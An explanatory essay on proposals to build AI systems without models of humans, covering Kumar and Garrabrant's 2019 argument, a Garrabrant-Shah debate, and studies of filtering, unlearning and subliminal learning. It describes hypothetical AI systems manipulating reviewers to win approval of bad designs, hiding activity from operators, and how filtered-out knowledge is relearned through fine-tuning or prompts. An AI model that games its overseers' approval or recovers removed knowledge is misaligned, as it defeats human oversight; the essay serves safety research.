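A hiring screener needs to ignore one or two facts about each applicant. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, made the case for a much broader restriction in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Under this restriction, an advanced AI system would know as little as possible about people in general.

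Kumar and Garrabrant write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They use "human model" to mean any learned model of people's preferences or approval, or any imitation of human thinking. One example is a network that predicts whether a person would approve of a described outcome. Many plans for making AGI safe rely on such models because nobody can write down everything people want, so the system learns it from what people say, do and approve of.

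### Audits that depend on human judgement

Suppose an AGI is built to design a transit system for a new city, and its developers first test the AGI on invented cities. Its designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. A design that looks good to the developers probably is good if the AGI knows nothing about people. But an AGI that has learned to predict the developers' approval can also win it by making bad designs look good.

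Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Half of the system's designs are good, and reviewers approve all of those. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, the probability that an approved design is good is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%

If the system knows which flaws reviewers overlook, and they approve 80% of the bad designs, the probability falls to 56%.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a model of humans increases the mutual information between the system's outputs and the reviewers' judgement, which makes that judgement a less independent check. They compare the system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so a high score mainly shows that the student can pass exams.

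Avoiding human models would not remove the problem entirely. Developers who reject a flawed design, adjust the system and test it again also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions, whereas a system with a human model can search for ways to win approval every time it runs. Adversarial erasure has the same weakness on a small scale, because it selects for representations that fool one particular adversary.

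Programming errors could also be more dangerous in a system that models humans. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective about human preferences, the system could pursue what people most want to avoid, whereas the same error in an objective about abstract puzzles would probably just make the system useless. Knowledge of psychology would also help a faulty system hide its activity, manipulate its operators or exploit their mistakes. Even if a system had the right goals, outsiders could try to control it by threatening the things those goals protect.

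Two further concerns are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and a system built to predict people's decisions might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase the second risk only slightly.

### Tasks that need no knowledge of people

Kumar and Garrabrant found that almost all engineering research on safe systems relied on human models, while work that avoided them was mostly theoretical. They wanted more engineering research without human models, with concrete designs that someone could try. They list existing ideas, including systems that people can safely interrupt, penalties for side effects, formally specified tasks, and containment. Some methods that use human feedback might also work with feedback from a program.

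They expect a system trained in computer-generated virtual worlds to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They also think developers should decide early whether to model humans, because it needs to be done very well if it is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one.

They concede four difficulties:

- It is unclear how to put such a system to good use. A machine that proves theorems does not by itself bring about a future that people want, so someone has to turn useful goals into tasks that do not refer to people.
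- Tasks carry traces of the people who set them. A transit system is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.
- Written specifications usually leave out things people care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without modelling people.
- Imitating human thinking may be the best way to do some tasks well.

Kumar and Garrabrant say that their arguments are not decisive and that other considerations might favour human models after all.

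### The cost to human oversight

In 2021, Garrabrant debated the proposal with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. By then Garrabrant's main reason for it had changed. He thought 20 years of work might let developers tell whether a system was reasoning about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for legitimate purposes from one that does so to manipulate them. A rule against all human models would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation.

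Shah's main objection was that the rule would prevent people from overseeing the system's reasoning. Developers can reward a system only for its results, or also for how it reached them. Rewarding results may give the system little information about people, for example when a program checks a mathematical proof. When people judge the reasoning, however, a system that learns to satisfy them also learns about them. Rewarding only results avoids this, but the system may then reach its answers in ways its developers would never have accepted. Shah expected good oversight to prevent manipulation even if the system learned something about people.

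Shah also argued that how much a system learns about people depends more on its task than on where its feedback comes from. As a rough illustration, he suggested that feedback on reasoning might increase the amount of information about people in a physics system tenfold, but in a marketing system by only 1%.

Garrabrant acknowledged the trade-off. He said that without feedback on reasoning, developers would need something like an evolutionary search, which might produce a system that thinks in an alien way, but that giving this feedback would prevent them from enforcing a rule against human models. He was unsure which risk was greater and wanted research on both approaches because neither satisfied him. Shah guessed that the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work, but still thought it worthwhile to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from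 sales and marketing.

Much of the disagreement was about how well people will be able to inspect a system's reasoning. Shah also pointed out a limit to the proposal that does not depend on this, which is that a far more capable system with goals of its own might study the world to get resources and quickly learn about the people in it. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on such systems forever.

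Garrabrant compared the check he had in mind to adversarial training that removes information about race from the last layer of a credit-scoring network. He wanted a similar but much better method for thoughts about people.

### From one attribute to human psychology

The record of that method suggests an argument that his check would fail:

1. Researchers find it hard to remove even one labelled attribute, such as gender, from a representation.
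2. Knowledge of human psychology is much broader than one attribute, and nobody has labelled it.
3. Removing something broad and unlabelled is harder than removing one labelled attribute.
4. Therefore, nobody can remove knowledge of human psychology from a system trained on human data or feedback.

The first premise holds for most of the methods tested with new attackers, but some recent ones have brought attackers close to chance. Removing an attribute can still make a model worse at its task, depending on how closely the attribute is tied to that task. Language models learn to predict what people write, so human psychology is part of their task, much as taste is for a film recommender. It has little to do with predicting the shape of a protein, the kind of scientific task Shah offered as an example of AI that needs no human model. The premise is therefore much stronger for language models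 than for specialised scientific systems.

The second premise is right about breadth, and the experiments on photographs showed that censoring a list of named attributes misses the others. However, a developer can penalise all information about the input without naming any attribute, and labels may be easier to get than the premise suggests. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled medical words in millions of words of text without human annotators. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that split a language model's internal vectors into about 16,000 separate features. One language model described each feature, and another picked out those about medicine. The researchers discarded poorly described features, which left 600, and labelled a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. Someone could search for features about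 emotion or persuasion in the same way, though the boundaries of those topics would be much vaguer.

The third premise seems obvious, but it treats psychology as a bigger version of gender. Gender differs from person to person, whereas much of psychology consists of what people have in common. Suppose that Z is the fact that reviewers read the first page of a report more carefully than the last. If this is true of every reviewer, Z has the same value in every training example, so its entropy is zero and

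I(h;Z) ≤ H(Z) = 0

By the leakage measure, no representation leaks a fact that is true of people in general, even if the network relies on that fact all the time. Such knowledge is in the network's weights, and a method that makes two groups' representations alike can't target it because it doesn't distinguish one group from another. The leakage experiments therefore give some evidence about whether a system can recognise the kind of person it is dealing with, but almost none about whether it understands how people in general behave.

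The conclusion also goes beyond the premises, which show at most that removal is hard. The conclusion concerns only removing knowledge of humans, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant want developers to avoid putting it in. If the argument succeeds, it supports their view that developers have to decide early whether to include that knowledge.

### An attacker and a system that uses what it knows

An attacker learns from labels how to recover information, but the worry about human models is that the system itself will use it. A system can contain recoverable information without using it. For example, one edit equalised language models' hiring decisions but probably left traces of race in the models. A transit planner might likewise contain traces of human psychology that never affect its designs.

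Building an AI without models of humans is less reassuring if the system continues to learn from people. Every approval or rejection is a label that can teach it which arguments persuade its reviewers. This gives the system much the same advantage as an attacker who trains new weights on an edited representation.

A probe can detect a subject in a model's internal vectors even when the model knows little about that subject. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on web text after filtering out medical content. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Yet a linear probe could tell medical from non-medical words in the filtered models' vectors almost as well as in an unfiltered model's, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The probes were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest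 that the models had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A similar probe for psychology could raise a false alarm about a system that knows almost nothing about people.

A partial reduction could still be useful. If the transit planner knew less about its reviewers and they approved 40% of its bad designs instead of 80%, the probability that an approved design was good would rise from 56% to 71%. Most of Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns are similarly matters of degree. But manipulation may require knowing only one dependable weakness in the reviewers.

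A reduction in a model's knowledge of humans also has to survive later training. Deleting knowledge from a finished model differs greatly in this respect from leaving it out of the training data.

### Deleting knowledge or leaving it out

Filtering removes text on a subject before a model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the final one.

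The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of this biology, which showed them each answer without the alternatives. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models substantially resisted relearning the subject for 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards added to a finished model.

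*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model. The unlearning method, RMU, trains the model to turn its internal vectors for a chosen subject into noise while preserving the rest. The researchers tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, and then measured how much biology text it took to bring its performance back to that of an ordinary model.

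| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Selective gradient masking, their own method, lets biology text change only a reserved part of the network, which they delete after training.

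Filtering sometimes has a smaller advantage. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical performance took only 1.5 times as much text after filtering whole documents as after RMU, but 13 times as much after removing individual medical tokens. They also calculated that an ordinary model could predict medical text as well as a filtered one using about one thirtieth of the filtered model's training compute if whole documents had been filtered, and less than one seven-thousandth if tokens had been removed. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models.

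Filters remove some documents they should keep and miss some they should remove. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of target documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are on the target subject. For every 100 target documents, it therefore discards about 125 others and misses two. When Shilov and colleagues tried to filter Spanish out of a collection of English and Spanish stories, the filter's effect weakened quickly if even a small share of the Spanish remained. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from occasional phrases.

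None of these researchers tried to remove knowledge about people, and a hypothesis from O'Brien and colleagues suggests that doing so would be much harder. They think filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They cite two studies in which filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack with harmful prompts.

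Some knowledge of human psychology is in texts that a filter could find, such as textbooks on persuasion and studies of common errors in reasoning. But people also reveal how they argue, flatter, take offence and make mistakes in almost everything they write. Filtering out only the textbooks and studies would leave most of this evidence in place, and filtering out all of it would leave a language model with hardly anything to learn from. A system trained on physics simulations would avoid the problem, but it would lack the abilities that language models get from human text.

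Leaving knowledge out also doesn't stop a system from acquiring it later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both trained further and given such a passage. A system that started without knowledge of psychology could similarly learn about people from a textbook or its operators' emails.

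### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

Filtering by subject assumes that a model learns about a subject only from text that mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues challenged this assumption with an experiment that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
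2. Discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. Train a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues trained each student model on 10,000 lists of numbers, then asked it 50 questions 100 times each. One of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. In one of the stronger cases, training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves raised that share to 50.4%.

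The effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that defines a model's identity. The table shows how often students mentioned wolves under each prompt, using the training setting that worked best for that prompt.

| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |
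| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |

The preference was strongest when the prompts matched. The 18% to 20% in the last column probably comes from the ChatGPT prompt itself, because the figure was similar whether the student had trained as Qwen or with no prompt.

The students learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They found no effect for dolphins, or with another model, Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour, but this conclusion covers only the open models they could study. Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a commercial service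 that does not disclose its training method.

The result is weak evidence that a system could learn psychology from data that never mentions people. The student had already learned about wolves from human text, and training on the numbers changed only how often it named them. The teacher was also a copy of the same model as the student, so its numbers could carry a signal that numbers chosen by a person might not.

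A developer who wants to train a physics system on problems written by a language model cannot be sure of removing the model's own tendencies by deleting every mention of people, because the wolf preference survived a filter that let through only numbers and separators. Nief and colleagues did not test a student that had never learned from human text, so their experiment cannot show whether such a student would acquire any of those tendencies.
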